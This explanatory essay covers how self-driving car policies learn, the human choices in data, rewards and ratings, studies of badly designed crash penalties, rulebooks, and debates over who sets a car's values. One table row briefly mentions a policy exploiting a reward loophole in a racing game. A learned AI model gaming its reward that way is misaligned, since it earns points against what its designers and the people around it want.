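# Human oversight of self-driving cars that learn: values, risk and liability

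## How does a self-driving car learn, and where do people steer the learning?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate and brake by itself. Its automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. For years engineers wrote most of that software by hand, as rules for specific situations. The core of a current system is a learned driving policy, a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned movement and learns how to drive from examples and scores. Waymo, which began in 2009 as a Google project, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had covered more than 200 million miles with no human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla, the electric car maker, trains a similar policy and sells it to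 private owners, who must watch it as it drives.

Nobody gives such a policy exact instructions for passing a parked van at a crosswalk, but people influence how the car does it at several different points between the first recorded drive and the moment the car reaches the van.

### Who drives and who watches

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, driver assistance, the software can control steering and speed together, but the person at the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a level 2 system. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that it needs constant human supervision despite its name. At level 3, conditional automation, the automated driving system (ADS) drives, and a person in the driver's seat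 stays ready to take over on request. At level 4, the ADS needs no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. Strictly speaking, a level 2 car has no ADS, though its learned policy may be much the same as the one in an ADS.

Level 4 cars still involve people. Test drivers sit in some cars during development, and companies employ remote assistance staff, who give a driverless vehicle information or advice without steering it. Tesla told the senator's office that its remote staff can also take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

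Here, a supervisor is a person who watches or advises the system, such as a driver at the wheel, a test driver or a remote assistant. The developer is the company that trains and releases the driving policy, and the operator is the company that runs the vehicles on the road. Waymo is both developer and operator. Wayve sells its driving software to car makers such as Nissan, according to an interview from Sequoia Capital, so the company that trains the policy can be different from the company whose brand is on the car.

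### From sensor data to a planned movement

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 miles an hour. A van parked just before the crosswalk hides part of the pavement, and someone behind it could be about to step out.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what happens next inside one of its cars. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect the van, the painted stripes and the visible pavement. An encoder network combines these readings over time into a list of objects and their properties, plus a denser numerical summary of the scene. A slower model, which handles images and language together, supplies hints about rare situations such as a burning vehicle, though an ordinary van would probably not require any. A decoder network then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which are sequences of positions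 the car could occupy over the next few seconds. Before the car follows a trajectory, a separate validation layer checks it against physical constraints and traffic law, and can block it.

Tesla has merged most of this into one step. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained in the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that a single network turns raw video into the next steering and acceleration commands. Engineers can prompt the same network to display the objects or road edges it has detected, but the driving does not depend on that display. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, objected to such designs in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Both companies have a commercial interest in defending their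 own approach, but they do disagree about how much checking should happen outside the learned part.

At the crosswalk, the car could hold its speed, slow to 20, or move towards the centre line to see behind the van. With nobody in sight, all three may well be lawful and physically feasible, so a validation layer would not block any of them. The choice then depends on the learned policy, and therefore on how people trained it.

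### Three ways of training the policy

Imitation learning trains a neural network to reproduce recorded human driving. The developer collects sensor recordings and the path the human driver took. The network predicts a path for each recorded moment, and training adjusts it to bring its predictions closer to the human paths. NVIDIA's dataset for its research model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) held 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. Each path the model predicts consists of 64 positions a tenth of a second apart, covering a little over six seconds of movement.

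Elluswamy defends this method by arguing that good driving is hard to write down. How early to brake for an obstacle depends on speed, comfort and the situation, and people recognise the right answer more easily than they can code it. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy also wrote that robots trained on recordings of people pick up values "aligned with what humans value." That claim is stronger than the method supports by itself, because an imitator learns what drivers did, and *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) warns that it may copy their bad behaviour too. *DriveZero* (2026) adds that each recording contains only one outcome, even where several actions would have been acceptable, and that dangerous deviations and recoveries from them are rare in the data. For example, on nearly every recorded drive past a parked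 van, nobody steps out, so holding speed looks harmless in the data.

Reinforcement learning supplies consequences. The policy drives, usually in simulation; a reward function, a formula that people write, scores the result; and training changes the policy so that the score rises. *Alpamayo-R1* first imitates human driving and then goes through this second stage. The part of its reward that concerns movement has three terms, which, arranged so that higher is better, amount to

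reward = −(*a* × squared distance from the human path + *b* × collision + *c* × jerk)

where collision is 1 if the planned path hits something and 0 if it does not, jerk is the abruptness of changes in acceleration, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the developer picks. For each scene the policy produces a group of candidates. Training makes those that beat the group's average score more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained version. Further terms reward the model for sound written reasoning and for acting in line with it. With the reasoning and consistency rewards but no safety reward, close encounters with other road users fell only from 6.9% to 6.2% of test cases; adding the safety reward brought them down to 3.7%. What people put into the formula plainly matters. So does what they leave out: these three terms contain nothing for a pedestrian who might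 have been behind the van but was not.

What a car learns also depends on the simulation. Waymo compares training on fixed recordings to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. A pedestrian, for example, steps out at the same moment whatever the car does. NVIDIA has therefore released software with simulated traffic that reacts. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes how the software runs the policy through continuous cycles of action and response.

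Reinforcement learning for driving still relies heavily on formulas written by engineers, according to *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Preference learning tries to spare engineers some of that work. In its basic form, people choose between possible manoeuvres, the developer fits a score to their choices, and training raises the policy's score. Developers often follow this method only loosely. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), who worked partly at the Chinese car maker Li Auto, started from moments when drivers had taken over from the system. They sorted these into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", used them to find scenes that showed driving style, and assembled 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving.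 They then rewarded the policy for driving similarly to those clips. People compared pairs of manoeuvres only after the training, as a test. Five annotators judged that the retrained policy matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original in about 75% of comparisons.

In an example from Li and colleagues that is directly relevant to the crosswalk, the original policy tended to stay behind some vulnerable road users (people without a vehicle body to protect them, such as pedestrians and cyclists) near a parked vehicle, while the retrained policy moved into the oncoming lane to pass them. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises the method for tuning style without explicitly considering safety. The criticism seems fair, because the strong results that Li and colleagues report on a standard driving benchmark are for the model before this tuning.

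Current systems mix these methods, usually starting with imitation. *OPTED* (2026) describes the later fine-tuning as increasingly critical, because adding more recorded driving alone brings diminishing returns. At Waymo, large "teacher" models train smaller "student" models that fit in a car, and the policy then practises in simulation with rewards and penalties. A separate AI system, the Critic, flags poor driving on the road, and the company generates better alternatives and trains on those. Waymo once relied heavily on human driving data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in that data. *DriveZero* trains its camera-based policy on the output of a reinforcement learner instead of human trajectories, though its scenes still come from recordings of real traffic. As developers move in this direction, the way ordinary people drive has less influence on the cars, and the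 fairly small number of people who write the rewards and critics have more.

### Where people make the choices

In rough order, from the first recording to the next version of the software, people make these decisions:

1. Selecting the driving data. Most driving is uneventful, so developers search for the rest. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of rare situations, ran automatic filters over 6.4 million miles of driving and kept 6,888 miles; human reviewers then discarded about 70% of that. Pedestrians who cross while something blocks the view were one of the things they searched for. A developer who leaves that category out gets a policy with little experience of vans at crosswalks.

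2. Labelling it. For *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators marked the driver's decision (yielding, say, or changing lane) and its visible causes, and removed clips of illegal or unsafe driving. Somebody therefore decides whether passing the van at 30 counts as unsafe. People checked only about a tenth of the labels, and other AI models produced the bulk.

3. Writing the reward. This covers both the terms and their weights, where a design error can teach every car the wrong lesson. NVIDIA ships its training software with default reward functions that developers can replace, and a busy team may simply keep them.

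4. Rating manoeuvres. Xu and colleagues had trained raters score three possible trajectories per scene. Each began at 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A rater who knows from the rest of the video that nobody was behind the van could dock a point for slowing down. Waymo offers the scores as a test for other researchers' models, though one outside team used them as a training reward and came top of the published comparison.

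5. Intervening on the road. A driver or test driver who brakes before the van overrules the policy on the spot.

6. Answering remote requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles. They do not monitor the cars continuously; they respond when a car sends a question, and the ADS can reject the advice. This is no help with a pedestrian stepping out, since the car would be past the van before anyone had read the question.

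7. Approving a release. Waymo says that it deploys a new version only once its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk, and that expert judgement supplements the measurements. Waymo (2025) has published the criteria.

The choice of data, the labels, the reward, the ratings and the release affect every car that runs the resulting software, while a takeover or a remote answer affects one car at one moment. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives an example of each. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told a stopped Waymo car that the school bus ahead did not have its signals on, and the car drove past the bus. A month earlier, during a federal inquiry into Waymo cars passing school buses, the company had issued a recall to change the software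 of 3,067 vehicles.

Takeovers can move from one group to the other. Li and colleagues used them as training data, and *Improving While Deployed* (2026) likewise proposes using imperfect human takeovers to train policies already in use. So a nervous driver who brakes at every parked van may unknowingly teach the whole fleet.

### The legal terms

If the car hits someone who steps out from behind the van, a court may have to decide which of these choices matters for liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. A product defect is a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings that makes the product's maker liable. Examples in a National Law Review advisory include an algorithm that fails to predict what pedestrians will do, a faulty sensor, and poor disclosure of the conditions in which the system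 works. According to the advisory, fault at level 4 could lie with the vehicle's manufacturer, the ADS provider or the remote operator, while at level 3 a late request to take over, or a person's failure to respond to one, could expose both the manufacturer and the person in the driver's seat to liability.

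## How does human judgement enter the reward a car learns from?

In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, the reward for a planned path has three weights that people chose. Any reward function of this kind adds up things that people do not normally measure in the same unit, such as minutes saved, a lurch that spills coffee, a solid line crossed and a broken leg. The weights set how much of one the car learns to trade for another, though engineers may never think of them that way. If the reward drops by 1 point for each minute of delay and by 3 points for a hard stop, the policy learns to accept two minutes of delay to avoid a hard stop, but not four.

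Some of the rewards that researchers have published make trade-offs that look very odd. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out several in full. In a 2020 reward for driving in a simulated city, the car lost 50 points for a collision, 50 for running out of time and 10 for running a red light. Under this reward, being late was as bad as crashing, and a crash was as bad as running five red lights. In a 2019 reward for motorway driving, the car gained half a point for each overtake and lost 10 for a collision, so twenty overtakes offset a crash.

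### The price of a crash

Suppose that completing a 10 km trip earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0, and a trip that ends in a crash costs *C* points. If the probability of a crash is *p*, the average reward for driving is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *C*

Driving and staying parked score the same when this equals 0, which happens at the indifference point, *p* = 1/(1 + *C*). Driving scores better than parking if the car crashes less often than that, and worse if it crashes more often.

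A value of *C* = 100 is too low to rule out frequent crashes, even though it makes a crash a hundred times as bad as a trip is good. Driving and staying at home score the same at one crash in 101 trips, or one every 1,010 km. At that rate, a commuter who covered 40 km a day could expect a crash every 25 days, and driving would still score no worse than staying at home. To accept no more than one crash per 800,000 km, which is 80,000 trips, the engineer needs *C* to be about 80,000.

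An engineer can rank outcomes correctly and still assign them numbers that reward bad risks, partly because hardly anyone can feel the difference between 100 and 80,000 when typing a number into a file. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example with 10 points for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing. The order is right, but a car that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than the 0 it would get for staying parked.

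Knox and colleagues suggest that one way to find a less arbitrary number is to express every outcome in money and add up the gains and losses of everyone affected. Government agencies already do part of this. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it derives from what people pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If a 10 km trip is worth $10, a fatal crash costs as much as 1.16 million trips are worth, so driving breaks even at one fatal crash per 11.6 million km. People may well object to either dollar figure, but both are stated openly. A single *C* also doesn't distinguish between a dented bumper, an injured passenger and a dead pedestrian.

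Even progress is hard to score. The obvious method, giving credit for each share of the route covered, gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers exactly halfway and to one that cancels half its bookings and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the taxi that cancels, and most passengers probably would too.

### What researchers rewarded before 2021

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in depth, usually asking the researchers for details missing from the papers. They also devised eight checks for faults in a reward function. Anyone can run most of these checks without training a car.

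| Check | What to look for | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for a way of driving, as well as for its results | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A drive that everyone considers worse scores higher | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more crashes than people would accept | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
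| Loopholes | The policy earns points through bad behaviour | One, in a racing game |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no term | No count; without a comfort term, harsh braking is free |
| Double counting | Two terms charge for the same harm | No count; a collision term and a repair term overlap |
| Trial and error | Engineers adjust the reward until training goes well | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
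| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the training set-up | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing a check in the top half of the table means that the reward function has a fault. The bottom half gives warnings.

Reward shaping means adding hints about how to drive to the reward. It is appealing because the real result of a drive arrives late, and a learner that gets no points for ten minutes has little to learn from. But hints can conflict with the purpose they are meant to serve. The reward in one paper penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. In safe forms of shaping, the engineer keeps the hints separate from the true reward and makes sure that they leave the best policy unchanged. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in depth had that separation.

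Knox and colleagues tested the preference order of ten reward functions by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash more points. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress. On Knox and colleagues' reading, a crash that wrecked the car subtracted 0.00002 points, which the car could regain by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A car that crashed halfway along a 1 km route therefore scored about 501 points, while a parked car scored 0. The CARLA reward gave the car some reason to avoid crashing, since a completed trip scored 1,003 points, but no reason to stay parked, however badly it drove.

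The remaining two reward functions score parking above a drive that is certain to crash, so they have an indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally. It was one collision per 1.02 km for one function and one per 0.11 km for the other. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans aged 16 and 17 drive per police-reported collision, then applied a 37-fold increase in risk to estimate how far they would drive per collision when drunk. The stricter of the two functions would still score driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, which implies that the teenagers would drive very roughly 2,000 km per collision.

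Some points count in the researchers' favour. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. The distances rest on estimated trip lengths, and the trips behind the two surviving rewards were only about 40 and 20 metres long, so a figure in kilometres makes them look worse than a figure per trip would. Police reports also miss minor bumps. But these points don't justify the rewards. For the 20-metre trip, a turn across an intersection, the reward function gives driving and waiting equal value when about one attempt in six ends in a crash.

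A better defence of a small crash penalty is that a beginner crashes constantly. If it loses 80,000 points for each crash, it may learn that standing still is its best option and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

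Developers now routinely take the former route, because they train by imitation before they use rewards. This is one reason to read the survey as history. Its nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020 and come mostly from work in simulators, where the aim was to get a car to learn at all. Newer rewards can take a different form. Alpamayo-R1's reward has no term for progress. It penalises squared distance from the path a human driver took, so a car that refuses to move loses points as the human path moves further ahead. The comparison with a parked car no longer works in the same way, but the reward still weighs collisions against something else, which is now distance from the human path. Leaving comfort aside, swerving away from that path to avoid a collision raises the score only if the weight on distance times the squared distance is smaller than the weight on collision.

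### Why experts write bad rewards

All eight research teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a car, and changed the reward's weights when they disliked something about the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiments to measure the effects of this method. Its survey of 24 specialists in reinforcement learning found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

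The experiments used a simulated creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its true score was the number of steps it spent without hunger. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received $40, and those whose creature finished in the top ten got another $10.

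Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did something other than the task when food and water were far apart. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible by itself, but when the rewards are added up over time, the highest-scoring policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants had chosen rewards this way, judging how good each situation was and forgetting that the points accumulate.

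The same mistake is easy to find in driving. In one reward from 2020 that Knox and colleagues examined, a car could earn up to 1 point for every tenth of a second of good driving and lost 1 point for a crash, so a minute of good driving could offset 600 crashes.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants "overfit" their reward, meaning that a reward they had tried and dropped did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. That is a fairly loose test, since one algorithm was enough. The computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained creatures on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by true score. When they changed how heavily the algorithm discounted future points, the new ranking bore almost no relation to the old one. So a reward that engineers have tuned until the car drives well may be good only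 for that algorithm with those settings. A grid with food and water is very different from a road, but I see no reason why a reward would be easier to design for a harder task with more terms.

Other researchers have tried to give engineers better tools for designing rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes software that searches for test scenes likely to expose a flaw in the current reward. In trials with a simulated designer, the useful scenes often looked easy. In one, the self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already argued that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants, and that this evidence is strongest in the situations the designer had in mind. A car trained on this principle would drive cautiously past a parked van if its designer had thought only about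 open roads. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a way to measure how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a particular person's, but warns that the measure misleads if people's stated preferences differ from what they really believe. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) moves from tuning rewards by hand to learning them.

### Learning a score from people's choices

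Few people can say how many points a near miss should cost, but most can say which of two manoeuvres they prefer. Preference learning turns such choices into a score. The usual formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, and work such as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) still cites their paper. If manoeuvre A has score *s*(A) and manoeuvre B has score *s*(B), then

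probability that a person picks A = exp(*s*(A)) / (exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer uses the formula in reverse, working out the scores from people's choices. If 80 out of 100 people prefer the car to slow for the van at the crosswalk rather than hold its speed, slowing must score higher by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4 points. From thousands of such comparisons, a neural network can learn to score manoeuvres that nobody has compared.

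The formula gives the same result for doubt and disagreement. All 100 people might lean slightly towards slowing and sometimes answer differently, or 80 might firmly want the car to slow and 20 firmly want it to keep going. Both cases give slowing a lead of 1.4, and a policy that maximises the score slows every time, so in the second case the car never does what the 20 want.

Rare disasters cause a different problem, because people's choices can show that a crash is bad without showing how bad. Suppose a developer shows people a parked car and a crash 1,000 times, and they choose the parked car every time. If the parked car leads by 10 points of reward, about one answer in 22,000 should favor the crash, while a lead of 80,000 points should produce no such answers. A thousand unanimous answers fit both, but the indifference point depends on the size of the lead. To learn that size, the developer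 would have to ask about gambles, such as whether a trip is worth a 1 in 80,000 chance of a crash, and people are not good at answering questions like that.

Recent driving research uses human raters in ways that reflect people's own preferences less than the theory suggests. Xu and colleagues employed trained raters for Waymo's dataset of rare situations. A rater watched a 20-second recording and marked when the hazard first became visible. A model proposed up to 64 paths the car could take from there, and software reduced them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The rater picked three, at least one of which had to be appropriate driving, and scored each one.

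The deductions that Waymo fixed in advance determine how different faults weigh against each other. A safety fault carries the same deduction as a breach of traffic law, or as two lesser faults, such as one needless braking and one hesitation. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide, but they do not choose the basic deductions. Xu and colleagues give no figure for how often raters agreed with each other.

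Xu and colleagues score a new model by comparing its planned path with each of the three rated paths and keeping the highest result. At higher speeds, a plan within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise of a rated path after three seconds gets that path's full human score, and a plan further away gets progressively less, down to a minimum of 4. The model trained with this score as its reward reached 7.99, while a similar model trained to stay close to the recorded path reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the reward, although the two models also differed in training data. The minimum of 4 is a weakness when the score is used as a reward, because a path that a rater scored 1 for hitting somebody gets the same 4 as a harmless path that no rater considered.

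In the study of aggressive driving by Li and colleagues, five professional annotators who regularly label driving style compared pairs of planned paths for 199 scenes. Without knowing which model had produced which path, they chose the one that better fitted the required style or called it a tie. The retrained policy's 75% success rate includes ties, so the annotators preferred the original policy in about a quarter of cases, even though Li and colleagues had picked the scenes because the original did badly in them. The researchers averaged the five annotators' scores and published no measure of agreement, so a reader cannot tell whether the annotators shared an idea of aggressive driving or had different ones.

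These annotators judged whether overtaking a cyclist in the oncoming lane looked aggressive, not whether the car should do it. The Waymo raters likewise applied a scale that their employer had written. In both projects, people used skilled judgement to apply values that came mostly from the company. *DriveDPO* fine-tunes explicitly towards safer paths instead of a style, which seems a better goal, but the developer chose that too.

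### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of people driving instead of asking them questions, and looks for a reward function that would make their driving sensible. In a simple version, engineers list the things that might matter, such as speed, smoothness and distance from pedestrians, and guess a weight for each. They compute how a car would drive if it maximised that reward, compare the result with the recordings, and adjust the weights. If the car would pass pedestrians more closely than people do, they increase the weight on distance. One common variant gives each possible path a probability proportional to exp(score), which extends Bradley and Terry's formula from two options to all possible paths.

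Imitation learning copies what drivers did, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward they were pursuing. A car could then apply that reward on roads where nobody has recorded any driving. But many rewards are consistent with the same driving. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, since it makes every path equally good.

Behaviour also depends on what the driver believes. At 30 miles an hour, a driver covers the last 50 metres before the crosswalk in a little under four seconds, and slowing to 20 adds about two seconds. Suppose the driver slows down, and that this would certainly prevent a collision with anyone behind the van. If the driver puts the chance of somebody stepping out at 1 in 10,000, they must consider a collision at least as bad as 20,000 seconds of delay, or about five and a half hours. If they put it at 1 in a million, the equivalent delay is at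 least 23 days. The recorded braking is identical in both cases. A driver who fails to slow may care little about pedestrians or may not have noticed the van.

Knox and colleagues add that engineers traditionally still choose which things might matter, so the method learns only their weights. Neural networks can relax that restriction. But there is no obvious way to check a learned reward when nobody knows the true one, and they consider it unacceptable to trust one blindly for driving. Their checks work on learned rewards as well as written ones, so a developer can at least compare the scores a learned reward gives to a crash and to a car that stays parked.

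A supervisor's intervention seems like better evidence because it is a judgement about this car at this moment. When the supervisor brakes, the developer has both the path the policy planned and the path the supervisor took instead. A natural approach is to record this as a choice of the supervisor's path over the policy's and feed it into Bradley and Terry's formula.

A takeover shows that the supervisor expected letting the car continue to be worse than intervening, but it does not show why. The supervisor may have feared a collision, felt sick, wanted to make a green light, or been embarrassed that the car was holding up traffic. Li and colleagues kept only the takeovers related to driving style and used them only to find suitable scenes.

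A takeover also does not show how bad the car's own action would have been, or whether the car would have taken it at all. The supervisor acts on a prediction, so if the car was about to brake anyway, the takeover corrects a mistake the car was not going to make. Knox and colleagues point out a related problem with miles per takeover, which California requires companies testing these cars to report. Cautious test drivers worsen that figure by taking over more often, even though they improve miles per collision by preventing crashes.

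The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret. The supervisor may approve of the driving, be looking at a phone, or have seen the danger too late. If training treats every stretch without a takeover as approved, it rewards some driving that nobody was watching.

Drivers probably also take over more often because of delay than because of sudden danger. A driver stuck behind a cyclist has plenty of time to lose patience and pull out, but a child who runs into the road may leave the driver no time to take over. A reward fitted to takeovers would then be based on many cases of delay and few of sudden danger. Only the person inside the car can take over, so the reward would include none of the cyclist's judgements.

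### Adding up or ranking

All the methods so far produce a single score, so enough of one good thing can offset some amount of a bad one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe an alternative that they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. For example, the speed-limit rule can count the seconds spent above the limit, and the rule against harming people can measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies.

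When the rules form a single ranking, the car compares two possible paths by the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. No gain in comfort can then outweigh an injury. If an obstacle blocks the lane and it is too late to stop, the car crosses a double solid line, because avoiding collisions ranks above obeying lane markings. A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked against each other, so a regulator might set the important priorities and let manufacturers decide the rest.

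The order also matters in everyday situations. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues had a car pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave room. It stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle when the order was reversed.

In another experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to brake and so a gentler impact. When they ranked collisions for which the car would be at fault above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way, which made the impact harder but left the car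 blameless. Some people will think that right and others will find it appalling, but a rulebook lets them see the rule they disagree about. In a weighted sum, the same choice might depend on a tiny difference in a coefficient, which would be hard to notice.

Strict ranking handles probabilities badly. Every trip carries some risk of injuring someone, so if the top rule is to keep that risk as low as possible, the car should stay parked however valuable the trip is. This amounts to setting *C* to infinity. The obvious fix is to count any risk below a threshold as zero, just as the clearance rule stops penalising the car once the gap is wide enough. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and one crash per 800,000 km is no easier to justify as a threshold than as the result of a weight. A threshold also gives the car no reward for reducing the risk further, even where doing so would add only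 a second or two to the trip.

A weighted sum deals with this well. A large benefit can justify a tiny increase in risk but not a large one, and safety improvements that sacrifice little else are always rewarded. The sum also provides the single number that reinforcement learning needs. But Knox and colleagues found that the trade-offs implied by the weights are hard to see and easy to get wrong, and that small gains can add up until they outweigh a death. They also doubt that adding is always the right operation, since a successful trip may require both arriving and not hitting anyone, with no credit for managing only one.

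In practice the two approaches overlap. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and in one of their experiments the choice of weight changed where the car switched lanes. The most sensible arrangement may be a short ranking at the top, with openly stated thresholds, and weighted sums for comfort and progress underneath. That would still need a good deal of work. NuTonomy's cars ran on about 15 rules in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including details such as not scaring farm animals. They also argued that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national and global regulation after an informed public debate, rather than from engineers, and the same argument applies to the value of *C*.

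## Who should decide the values a self-driving car follows?

Whoever sets *C*, the penalty for a crash in the reward function, decides how much danger a car may create to shorten a trip. At present, an engineer at the developer usually sets it. Censi and colleagues would leave the choice to regulators. Other writers would let the person in the car decide, or compute *C* from public preferences, and at least one philosopher would prefer that nobody program such choices at all.

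Most of this literature is about unavoidable crashes, which are rare. But the arguments about who should decide apply to ordinary driving too, because a car that passes a parked van at a crosswalk is also trading one person's time against another's safety. To be useful there, a proposal has to produce something a developer can train on, such as a weight, a ranking or a limit.

### The person in the car

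The philosopher Jason Millar argues that the owner should decide. Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) asks readers to imagine riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a tunnel, a child runs out and trips, too late for the car to stop. The car can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar calls this the tunnel problem. He thinks it has no correct answer, so designers should not pick one for everybody. He sees the passenger's choice as an end-of-life decision, which in medicine belongs to the patient. Doctors who impose a treatment on someone who has refused it are being paternalistic, even if they mean well.

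*Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015) made the argument more general. A moral proxy is someone who decides on another person's behalf, like a relative who speaks for an unconscious patient. Millar argues that a device can also be a proxy, for whoever set it to act in a certain way. If engineers program a car always to protect its passenger, the car is the company's proxy, even when the passenger would rather die than hit a child. Millar thinks designers should ask owners only about choices serious enough to need consent, much as doctors do with patients, and not about every possible crash.

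The obvious problem with letting the owner decide is that the choice also puts the child's life at risk, whereas a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own. A comment on *The Tunnel Problem*, a reply to Millar on Oxford's Uehiro ethics blog, offers a better comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Millar does accept some limits. According to the reply, he considers it absurd to let an owner choose a car that swerves only to avoid males. But if some settings are off limits, someone other than the owner has to decide which ones.

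It is also unclear whether people want owners to decide. In Carleton University's *Should your driverless car kill you* (2015), Millar reports an online reader poll in which 44% said the passenger should have the final say and only 12% chose the manufacturer. The respondents were volunteers, and even among them 56% did not choose the passenger.

### A knob for the value of a life

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) designed the control that Millar's argument requires. Their knob has three basic positions: altruistic, which puts other people first; impartial, which counts everyone equally; and egoistic, which puts the passengers first.

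Contissa and colleagues want the passenger to set the knob partly for legal reasons. A driver who kills someone to escape death can often invoke necessity, a defence that excuses people who act to escape a grave danger they did not cause. A programmer is in no such danger, so the defence may well fail. Contissa and colleagues think it could apply if the passenger sets the knob, because the passenger's own life is at stake, although the passenger might still owe compensation.

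In a real emergency nobody knows for certain who will die, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. The passenger picks a weight *x*, between 0 and 1, for their own life, and the life of a person outside gets 1 − *x*. If swerving endangers the passenger and going straight endangers a pedestrian, the car compares

cost of swerving = *x* × probability that the passenger dies

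cost of going straight = (1 − *x*) × probability that the pedestrian dies

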